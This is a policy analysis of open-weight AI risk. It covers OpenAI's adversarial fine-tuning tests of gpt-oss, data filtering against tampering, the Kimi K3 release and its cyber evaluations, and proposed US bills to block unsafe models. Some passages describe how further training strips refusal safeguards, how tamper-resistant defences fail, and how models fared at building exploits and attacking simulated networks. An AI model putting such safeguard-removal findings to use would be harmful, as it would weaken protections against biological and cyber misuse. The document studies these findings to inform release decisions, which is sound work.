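SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so OpenAI compared them itself and found them competitive with the biology version.

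In the comparison, OpenAI did not give the other open models the same further training as gpt-oss. An attacker could have improved those too, so the study probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of them, which strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little. The models already available may also have been more dangerous than their scores suggest.

### The hacking tests

OpenAI trained and tested the model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a program or decodes a message to find a hidden string of text. It trained the model on 264 puzzles and kept a set of professional-level ones for the final test. The extra training raised the score slightly, but within the margin of error. According to the model card, the trained version scored three percentage points below o3.

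OpenAI also ran five simulated attacks on computer networks, and every model scored 0% without help. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success when OpenAI supplied a rough plan, but the model card reports none.

Many of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code on a private computer could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably could not.

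General progress in AI removes weaknesses like these. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could sometimes take over a simulated corporate network, though not the same one, so a score of zero in August 2025 is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

### From the results to the decision to publish

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after the further training. Wallace and colleagues add that another open model already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. They conclude that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and say that these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

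The argument about marginal risk is fairly convincing for August 2025. The claim that the model was below High is harder to assess, because o3 was close to that level. In July OpenAI had treated a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A modified gpt-oss that matched o3 on SecureBio's tests may therefore not have been far below High. If OpenAI had misjudged the risk, it could add safeguards to ChatGPT Agent but not to copies of gpt-oss.

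Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in the study. The training data was fairly small and included no real zero-day flaws. The software around the model was simple, and better software might have improved its performance. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for harmful work, and several results had margins of error of a few points. An attacker might also make the model more capable by training it on the biological material that OpenAI had left out of the original training data.

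### What the outside reviewers asked for

Before the release, OpenAI sought outside criticism of its method from SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the urgent ones.

Some of these changed the tests. OpenAI added training material on faulty laboratory procedures and built TroubleshootingBench, which was less likely than ProtocolQA to overlap with material the model had already seen. It updated an old virology test, ran the hacking model with stronger supporting software, and separated refusals from failures caused by lack of ability. It had found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and ran all the models again.

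The model card lists three urgent recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt. The first was to have the model produce several answers on every test and pick the best. OpenAI had done this on some tests and expected little gain on the others. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI thought this would leave a major gap. The third was to calculate how much an attacker could gain by using an open model only for the questions that a closed model refuses. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions.

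METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of them as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. The more important disagreement is over what counts as High. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed, and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or explain how it chose them. Readers can therefore check many of the scores, but not whether those scores justify the conclusion that the model was below High.

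METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI limited it to suggestions the company could carry out within 14 business days, which ruled out work such as a long laboratory study. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, or what might happen if someone retrained the model with a larger budget than OpenAI had assumed. A biology start-up, for instance, might improve the model for legitimate work and publish the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but states that its conclusions did not change.

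### Whether safeguards can survive publication

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but its own researchers brought the refusal rate close to zero without making the model noticeably less capable. Other published models have had the same problem. Many researchers have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, meant to keep working when somebody modifies the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undid the existing ones.

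A refusal leaves the knowledge in the model, so preventing the model from learning it might be a more durable safeguard. OpenAI partly did this with gpt-oss by filtering harmful material out of its training data and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. The two performed about equally well in biology, so the reduction seems to have made little difference.

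O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, filtered more thoroughly. They trained several models from scratch, using the same design but different training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. A program first checked every document against a list of terms connected with dangerous biology, and more than 90% contained too few to need further attention. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the rest, which were 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

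In another version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that stage to 5%. The review took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, so the extra computation is not a serious obstacle.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

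The filtered models also substantially resisted tampering through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text did not weaken them, but it quickly defeated circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. This matters for open models because many companies adapt them for innocent purposes and could disable a fragile safeguard by accident.

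How well this protection works depends on the attacker's resources. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which costs roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had at least $1 million. The 300 million tokens used in the attack were also only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues show that filtering makes cheap tampering much less useful, but not that it would stop a well-funded group from training the missing knowledge into the model.

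Filtering fails more clearly when somebody gives the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering, and the filtered models then did well. Circuit-breaking helped, so the two methods complement each other, but every defence they tried failed when an attacker combined further training with supplied text. The researchers note that someone who can already find the right text may not gain much from the model. That argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a capable model that can combine many papers into a plan.

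Filtering is also likely to work better for some dangers than others. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is specialised, so a developer can remove it without making the model worse at most other work. Hacking, however, depends on general coding and reasoning skills that customers want. The test models were small and not competitive with the best models of their size, and the questions measured factual knowledge, not the ability to plan and carry out an experiment.

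*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is about problems that researchers have yet to solve. For now, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume, as OpenAI did in its tests, that a capable attacker can overcome the safeguards.

### A laboratory trial with novices

OpenAI's biology tests measured a model's knowledge, but High is defined by what a novice can do with the model's help. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested novices directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models or the internet alone for practical tasks relevant to dual-use synthetic biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. They registered their plan in advance, had the results judged independently, and describe the trial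 as the largest public one of its kind.

Four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people somewhat or more than doubled their chance of success.

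The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference in the share of novices who completed the whole sequence runs from nine percentage points lower with the models to six points higher. With groups of this size, the researchers could reliably have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 6.6% to more than 20%.

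The trial also shows why a high score on a written test can mislead. Hong and colleagues point out that such tests do not measure manual skill or whether a novice knows what to ask. The results are mildly reassuring about gpt-oss, since o3, a model of the same period, was generally stronger in biology. But they appeared six months after OpenAI published the weights. A trial of this kind is too slow to inform most release decisions unless developers delay them.

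The results don't transfer to later models. A newer model might explain a failed experiment better, or guide a novice through the work even if the novice doesn't ask the right questions. People also get better at using these systems. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so claims that a recent open model would or would not help a novice still depend mostly on written tests. Nor can the results be extended to trained biologists, who can already do the manual work and might benefit from advice that a beginner could not use.

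### When small steps add up

Suppose that developers may publish any model that adds less than a small amount of risk, m, to what is already available. After n releases, the total increase can approach

n × m

although every release met the rule. If the best open model scores 30% on a laboratory test and each new release scores four points higher, the seventh release will score 58%, above the 54% that OpenAI used as its higher expert baseline on ProtocolQA. Four points can be within the margin of error, so each developer could honestly report no clear advance.

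Something like this happened on a small scale during the gpt-oss tests. OpenAI at first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and the model card cites their strength as a reason to think that gpt-oss would not significantly advance biological capability. gpt-oss was as capable as before, but it now added less to what open models could already do. Once published, it became part of the baseline for the next developer, and it raised that baseline on TroubleshootingBench, where it was clearly ahead of the other open models.

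The marginal standard still makes sense for a single developer. If an equally capable model is freely available, withholding another one denies researchers and businesses its benefits and does little to hinder attackers. Small steps can also be safer than one large jump if defenders use the extra time to adapt, which is the fifth step of the framework. But the standard doesn't help a government judge whether the whole series of releases has become dangerous, since every developer can point to the release before its own.

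Wallace and colleagues recognised the problem and recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Under an absolute limit, a developer would withhold any model above a certain level of dangerous ability, however small its lead over existing models. The limit would have to apply before the first such model was published, because after that, other developers would lose business by obeying it and would prevent little harm.

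Another remedy is for a regulator to compare each new model with the open models available on a fixed date, so that the assessment includes the accumulated increases. Kapoor and colleagues allow baselines other than the present situation, including hypothetical ones. California's SB 53 goes further in one respect, because it does not let a developer excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's.

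Developers or regulators could also reassess models after publication. They could then warn defenders if an old model had become more useful to attackers, perhaps because somebody had built better tools around it. The results could also help them decide whether to publish the next model, though it would be too late to withhold the old one.

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. They called for research on preventing harmful further training, and for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks. Such defences would protect against misuse of every model, including those already published, but a developer deciding whether to release a model usually does not control them. It has more control over setting an absolute limit. For the limit to be credible, the developer has to publish it before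 testing the model, as METR asked OpenAI to do for High.

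## Kimi K3: open weights near the frontier and the dispute over restricting them

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. K3 came close to the best American models on many general tests but was well behind them at hacking. Americans were already arguing over whether to restrict open weights, and the release made it more urgent to work out what one country gains from restrictions while developers in another keep publishing weights.

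### The model and its licence

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that the largest earlier Chinese models had 1.6 trillion in total.

Moonshot stores most of the weights at about four bits each, but the files still total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Holding them in memory takes at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, while gpt-oss-120b needs one. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, 20 chips cost about $60 an hour. Few hobbyists would pay this for long, but a company or a criminal group easily could.

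Most people will therefore use K3 through a host. When Willison wrote about the published weights on 27 July, seven providers already offered it on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. Most charged Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

K3's licence requires a business that sells hosted access to models to get a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if the business and its affiliates have had revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls that amount "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source". The distinction could matter in Europe, because K3's licence may not meet the conditions of the AI Act's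 open-source exemption.

Moonshot had practical reasons to publish Kimi K3's weights. Three days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Other companies can serve the customers Moonshot cannot, and the licence lets it negotiate a share of their revenue. Moonshot was also reportedly seeking $2 billion from investors before a possible Hong Kong stock market listing, and wide use of its model would help it with both.

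### Training compute and distillation

The model card does not give the number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot calculate K3's training compute from it. They can work out how many tokens it would take to reach each legal threshold. With 104 billion active parameters, the 6ND estimate gives

10^25 / (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13 tokens

or 16 trillion, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. K3 could thus be on either side of the European threshold, though reinforcement learning and synthetic data would add to the total. The American threshold of 10^26 would require 160 trillion tokens. That is about ten times Meta's figure, so California's and New York's laws very probably do not treat one of the world's strongest open models as a frontier model.

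Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* claims that K3's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient overall as those of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. This is the company's own figure, but it is close to the 2.8-fold annual improvement that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models in general. If Moonshot's figure is right, a K3-style training run of 10^25 operations would achieve about as much as a K2-style run of 2.5 × 10^25.

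In February Anthropic had accused Moonshot of collecting 3.4 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that copying from closed American models accounts for at most a small part of K3's ability, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and architecture. Anthropic's count of exchanges and K3's test scores are not enough to determine how much the copying helped.

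### Results on general tests

Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The table shows selected results from K3's model card. Moonshot measured some of them itself and took the others from other companies or public leaderboards. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was one of the strongest earlier open-weight models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
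|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.2 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 27.1 | 20.9 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 | 46.2 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.4 | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 49.5 | – |

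Anthropic's safeguards may explain some of K3's lead over Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon. Fable 5 fell back to an older model on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. Moonshot also ran each model with different software, but this is less of a concern because K3's score on DeepSWE was nearly the same with Moonshot's own software (67.5) as with the leaderboard's (67.3).

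Outside rankings broadly match Moonshot's account. Vals AI, a testing company, placed K3 second overall, behind Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which both came out before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Results on hacking tests

K3 did much worse at hacking. The British and American testing bodies, AISI and CAISI, tested it together on Moonshot's hosted service and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The test uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and measures how far a model gets in turning each one into a working attack. K3 never reached the last stage, which is running any code the attacker chooses, while the best models reached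 it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The agencies also ran The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network that Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts and was apparently the first open-weight model to do so in these tests. Two of the best closed models had finished it in six and seven of ten attempts.

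One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 44%. But each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which cost between $300 and $1,500 at Moonshot's prices. An attacker could afford dozens of attempts, though on a real network the failures might alert the defenders.

K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to build exploits or attack the network. Moonshot's model card has no section on safety, and Moonshot does not appear to have published anything like OpenAI's test of a version of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made more dangerous. AISI and CAISI do not report training K3 further for hacking, so their results understate what a skilled attacker could do after fine-tuning the published weights. For the American models, the agencies switched off the safeguards that sit outside the model to measure full ability, so ordinary users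 would have got less help than the agencies did.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 solved at least one challenge in a set where GLM-5.2 had solved none, because it could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks. On a harder set, FrontierCyber, K3 made progress but had no verified solutions. By the standard of marginal risk, K3 therefore added moderately to what open models could already do.

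The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at ordinary coding. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so a data set built from Claude's answers would contain few answers to such requests. This would explain the scores, but so would Moonshot training K3 less on exploits. If Interconnects is right that distillation contributed little, the filters cannot explain much of the gap. Whatever the cause, scores on public coding tests are a poor guide to a model's hacking ability.

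### Measuring the open-closed lag

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Using this index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, from 2023 to 2025. For the first five months of 2026, it puts the average at four months and 8 points.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* explains the later figure. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the time since that date, and the published figure is the average of these lags. Epoch judged significance by repeatedly resampling the test results and recalculating the scores to estimate how much they could vary by chance.

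For example, suppose the best open model on 1 April scores 150, while one closed model scored 152 in November and another scored 157 on 1 January. If the 2-point difference could be due to chance but the 7-point difference could not, the lag is counted from 31 December. It is then about three months, even though a closed model first passed 150 in November. This rule shortens the lag by treating an open model as level with a closed one when the difference could be due to chance. That may be why a gap of 8 points, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, corresponds to only four months, even though OpenAI released those two models more than six months apart.

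The change from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling behind. A few releases can move a five-month average, and the period ended before either Fable 5 or K3 came out.

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. It bases this on a comparison of open models with earlier closed models that performed about as well on its cyber tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's conclusion that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform similarly to earlier closed models, and reports that the gap has shrunk this year. K3's result on The Last Ones fits the estimated range. It averaged 17 steps, just above the 16 that AISI had measured for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released about five months earlier, in February, and below the 22 that Mythos Preview completed in April.

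A weakness in one area, like K3's at hacking, may not show up in an overall index. AISI's measure avoids this problem but covers only one danger, and nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of the lag in biology. Both measures also depend on which closed models outsiders can test. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before announcing it, so open models lagged Anthropic's internal models by more than a comparison of public releases would suggest.

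Another problem is that the lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. The blogger scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Governments mostly need the second figure, which depends on future computing power and talent. If progress on closed models speeds up, an open model can be four months behind today's standard and still need eight months to reach it.

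How close a model seems to the frontier also depends on when it is released, because models improve in jumps. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi recalls that DeepSeek released R1 just before a series of American models, and within two weeks it was clear that American companies were still ahead. He sees K3 as several months behind the American models and in line with the existing Chinese trend. Events since July tend to support him. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against K3's 32%, though Astra's training data may have contained some of the answers.

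### The case for open weights

The July 2026 letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" and the chip maker Nvidia defend open weights on grounds of competition, cost, security through scrutiny, and independence from a few suppliers.

The argument from independence has the best recent evidence. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June, its customers lost the model within hours because of a government order that wasn't directed at them. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers doesn't face that risk, though a company using K3 would still depend on Moonshot for the next version.

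K3 also offers some support for the argument about scrutiny. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, whereas with the weights they could have run any test. But scrutiny improves security less for open-weight models than for ordinary software. When somebody finds a flaw in an open-source program, users can protect themselves by installing the repaired version. A developer can release a more cautious version of a model, but an attacker will keep using the old one.

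Companies hosting K3 had not undercut Moonshot's price by the day the weights came out, though they may compete harder over time. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, K3 cost about an eighth of what Anthropic charged its partners for Mythos Preview, which was better at hacking. The argument from competition also applies internationally, since businesses that want open weights will build on Chinese models if American companies release few of their own.

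Nvidia would profit from wider use of open models because they create many smaller buyers for its chips. Dell's page for K3, for instance, lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. Hosted models also need Nvidia's chips, but a few very large companies buy much of that hardware, and some of them design their own chips. Companies that build products on other developers' models also gain from open models, because they can bargain with several hosts or run the model themselves.

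### Anthropic, OpenAI and US officials

Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants safety reviews of both open and closed models. The American scheme for testing models before release reportedly exempts open ones, and Anthropic's proposal would end that exemption. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the change, since K3 competes with Claude at a lower price and open developers now avoid a testing delay that Anthropic may face.

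The same review would affect open and hosted models differently. A hosted model can pass because of its filters, account checks and monitoring, but these safeguards are lost when a model's weights are published. If reviewers judged a model by what an attacker could do with it, an open model would fail at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. This difference is justified because the risks differ, but applying the same review to both could in practice keep the strongest models closed.

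Dean Ball, who argued for regulating developers as organisations before he became OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went much further than Anthropic. According to Scientific American, he wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". The post was personal and does not establish OpenAI's policy. OpenAI earns most of its money from hosted models, but it has also published the open-weight gpt-oss.

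Some US officials favour bans on particular models. Such a ban would not affect American open models, and officials could impose it in response to a specific test result or to concern about a Chinese supplier. Interconnected saw new American bans as a risk to Moonshot's plan to earn money from an open model. That plan depends on agreements with cloud companies, many of them American. Officials who want to protect American developers from cheap competition could also present a ban as a security measure, so it matters whether they publish the evidence for it.

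### How much Americans use open models

A House committee report published in November 2026 found that 60% of US token requests on OpenRouter went to open models in August. This shows that many American developers choose open models when they can easily compare them with closed ones. It is a poor estimate of the national share, because people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic do not go through OpenRouter. If OpenRouter handled 5% of all American requests, and open models received 10% of the rest, their total share would be

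0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 10% = 12.5%

Those two inputs are invented, but they show how far one service's figure can be from the national one. Open models also tend to be cheaper, so their share of spending on OpenRouter, as opposed to use, is probably well under 60%.

The figure also does not measure dependence on China, since open models include American ones such as gpt-oss. Even an American company that uses K3 does not depend on Moonshot the way a Fable 5 customer depends on Anthropic. If Moonshot closed or Beijing ordered it to stop serving Americans, copies on American servers would keep working. The company would lose future improvements and eventually have to move to another model, though a ban by Washington could disrupt it sooner.

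### China's position

Chinese authorities have supported open models. The Beijing city government, for example, publicised K3 on its English-language website in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, which repeated Moonshot's claim about efficiency. A city's promotion of a local company is only weak evidence of national policy. Chinese developers also have business reasons to publish their models, such as Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity. Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent, two large Chinese technology companies.

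Since July, signs have emerged that Beijing may limit open releases. Its reasons would be similar to Washington's. Foreign attackers can use K3 against Chinese networks as easily as Chinese attackers can use it abroad, and as Chinese companies catch up, the government may become less willing to share their best work with competitors. As of early December 2026, Beijing does not appear to have imposed a general ban on publishing weights. A limit would apply only to future models, since K3's weights are already on computers around the world.

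If Beijing is considering limits on open weights, continued Chinese publication is partly a policy choice, which American decisions might influence. Supporters of open weights often treat continued publication as certain.

### Whether one country's restriction is pointless

The argument from foreign release is that an American restriction on publishing weights would not stop attackers, because they could download a Chinese model. This is correct for models no more dangerous than the best foreign open one. After 27 July, withholding the weights of an American model with K3's abilities would have denied attackers almost nothing and left American researchers and businesses with one less alternative to a Chinese model.

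The argument fails for a model that is well ahead. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had a model that finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Three months later, K3 finished it in one of ten and completed fewer steps on average. If AISI's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months also holds in the future, they would have reached Mythos Preview's April level between August and November, and withholding the weights would have delayed attackers by about four to seven months.

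The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. In about the first six weeks of Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers fixed 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. At that pace, fixing all of them would take about ten months, longer than the lag. Maintainers may well get faster. Still, a delay of a few months is clearly useful but not enough by itself.

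An American restriction on open weights might also slow the development of the foreign models that are said to make it pointless. If an American company published a model at Fable 5's level, Moonshot and its competitors could fine-tune it or study its design instead of building their own. If The Decoder's explanation of K3's weak hacking scores is right, restrictions on hosted American models have already limited what Chinese developers could copy, which would strengthen this point.

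A ban on using K3 inside the United States would do less against attackers. It could make American cloud companies stop hosting the model, but a foreign criminal could rent chips elsewhere. Casual users would be more inconvenienced than by a ban on a small model, because few people can run 1.56 terabytes of weights at home. The ban would mostly affect law-abiding American companies, including those that use K3 to find flaws in their own software. It would be easier to justify as protection against a hidden fault in the model or reliance on a Chinese supplier. Officials would need evidence of one of those problems, and K3's cyber scores do not provide it.

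## Proposed rules for when weights must stay closed

Nobody can take back published weights, so a rule for keeping dangerous weights closed has to apply before release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues against treating the choice as either open or closed, because open models widen access to powerful tools but also let people bypass the safeguards. Companies, legislators and researchers have since proposed several rules for which models to hold back. These rules differ mainly in what triggers a block on release and who may impose it.

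### Meta's own rule

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when its main models were still the open-weight Llama family. The framework grades a model by how much it would help someone cause a specified catastrophe, such as a biological attack. A model at the High level would help significantly but not enough to fully enable the catastrophe, and Meta keeps it inside the company until safeguards reduce the risk. A model at the Critical level would uniquely enable the catastrophe, and Meta stops developing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts Meta among nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds.

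The condition for releasing a High model is much harder to meet with open weights, because filters on Meta's servers protect only a hosted model. Meta could therefore approve a model for hosted access but refuse to publish its weights. The word "uniquely" also makes the rule depend on marginal risk, because Meta's model no longer uniquely enables an attack once another company publishes a model that can do the same. The rule's main weakness is that Meta applies it to itself and can rewrite it.

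In 2024 Meta published the weights of its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced. In 2026 Meta kept Muse Spark closed and published the weights of Muse Glimmer. The framework would explain this if Meta's tests put Spark at High without hosted safeguards and Glimmer below it. A commercial motive would explain it equally well, since a company can sell access to a closed model, and competitors find it harder to copy. To justify withholding Spark's weights on safety grounds, Meta would need test results for both models after further training by a simulated attacker, like those OpenAI produced for gpt-oss.

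### Bills that would let the government block a model

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms that Senate aides and others described to Reuters. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court.

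The bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. None of the three publishes the weights of its best models, so the bill might not cover any open-weight models at first. The senators had not released any text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power to give the government. The definition of "unsafe" will matter most for open weights. Officials could judge a model with its safeguards in place or by what an attacker could turn it into, and many models would pass only the first test.

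Anthropic has drafted a bill, which Politico first reported on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block the release or use of a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models periodically, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Only the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

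The numbers match those in California's SB 53, but that law uses them to define the risks a large developer must assess, while Anthropic's draft makes them the condition for stopping a model. The draft also requires the risk to be imminent, while SB 53 requires it to be material. The imminence requirement makes the draft a poor fit for open weights. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in March, and a group spends a year fine-tuning the model and preparing an attack. The risk may not have been imminent in March, when refusing the release would have worked. A year later the risk is imminent, but the judge can suspend only the developer's own service.

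Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The trigger concerns future harm, so a judge could still find that a model met it, but would have no past case for comparison. The reported trigger also sets no minimum probability, so one judge might act on a 5% chance of disaster while another might require better than even odds. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the draft comes from a company it would regulate.

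Anthropic describes the bill as an expression of its earlier policy proposals. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with little revenue, which the state laws can miss. The framework has no separate rule for open weights. One option would let an agency act when a risk assessment or an outside evaluation finds that a model, as deployed with its safeguards active, still poses a significant catastrophic risk. Another passage would hold equally capable models to the same standards. If an agency refused an open model and allowed an equally capable hosted one, the open developer could cite that passage in court, and the agency would have to argue that the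 comparison includes safeguards.

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, in summer 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order against a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could stop publication within hours. The bill would also give the executive branch the clear statutory authority it lacked when it used a very similar power against Fable 5.

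The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft counts a model as frontier only above 10^26 operations. At that threshold, the draft probably wouldn't cover an American developer that published a model like Kimi K3.

An earlier bill, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has the same problem. It would require the Energy Department to test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would make deployment conditional on compliance. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Testing before deployment suits open weights because the results arrive while a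 release can still be prevented. But open developers are often efficient, so their capable models could stay below a threshold that only Congress can change.

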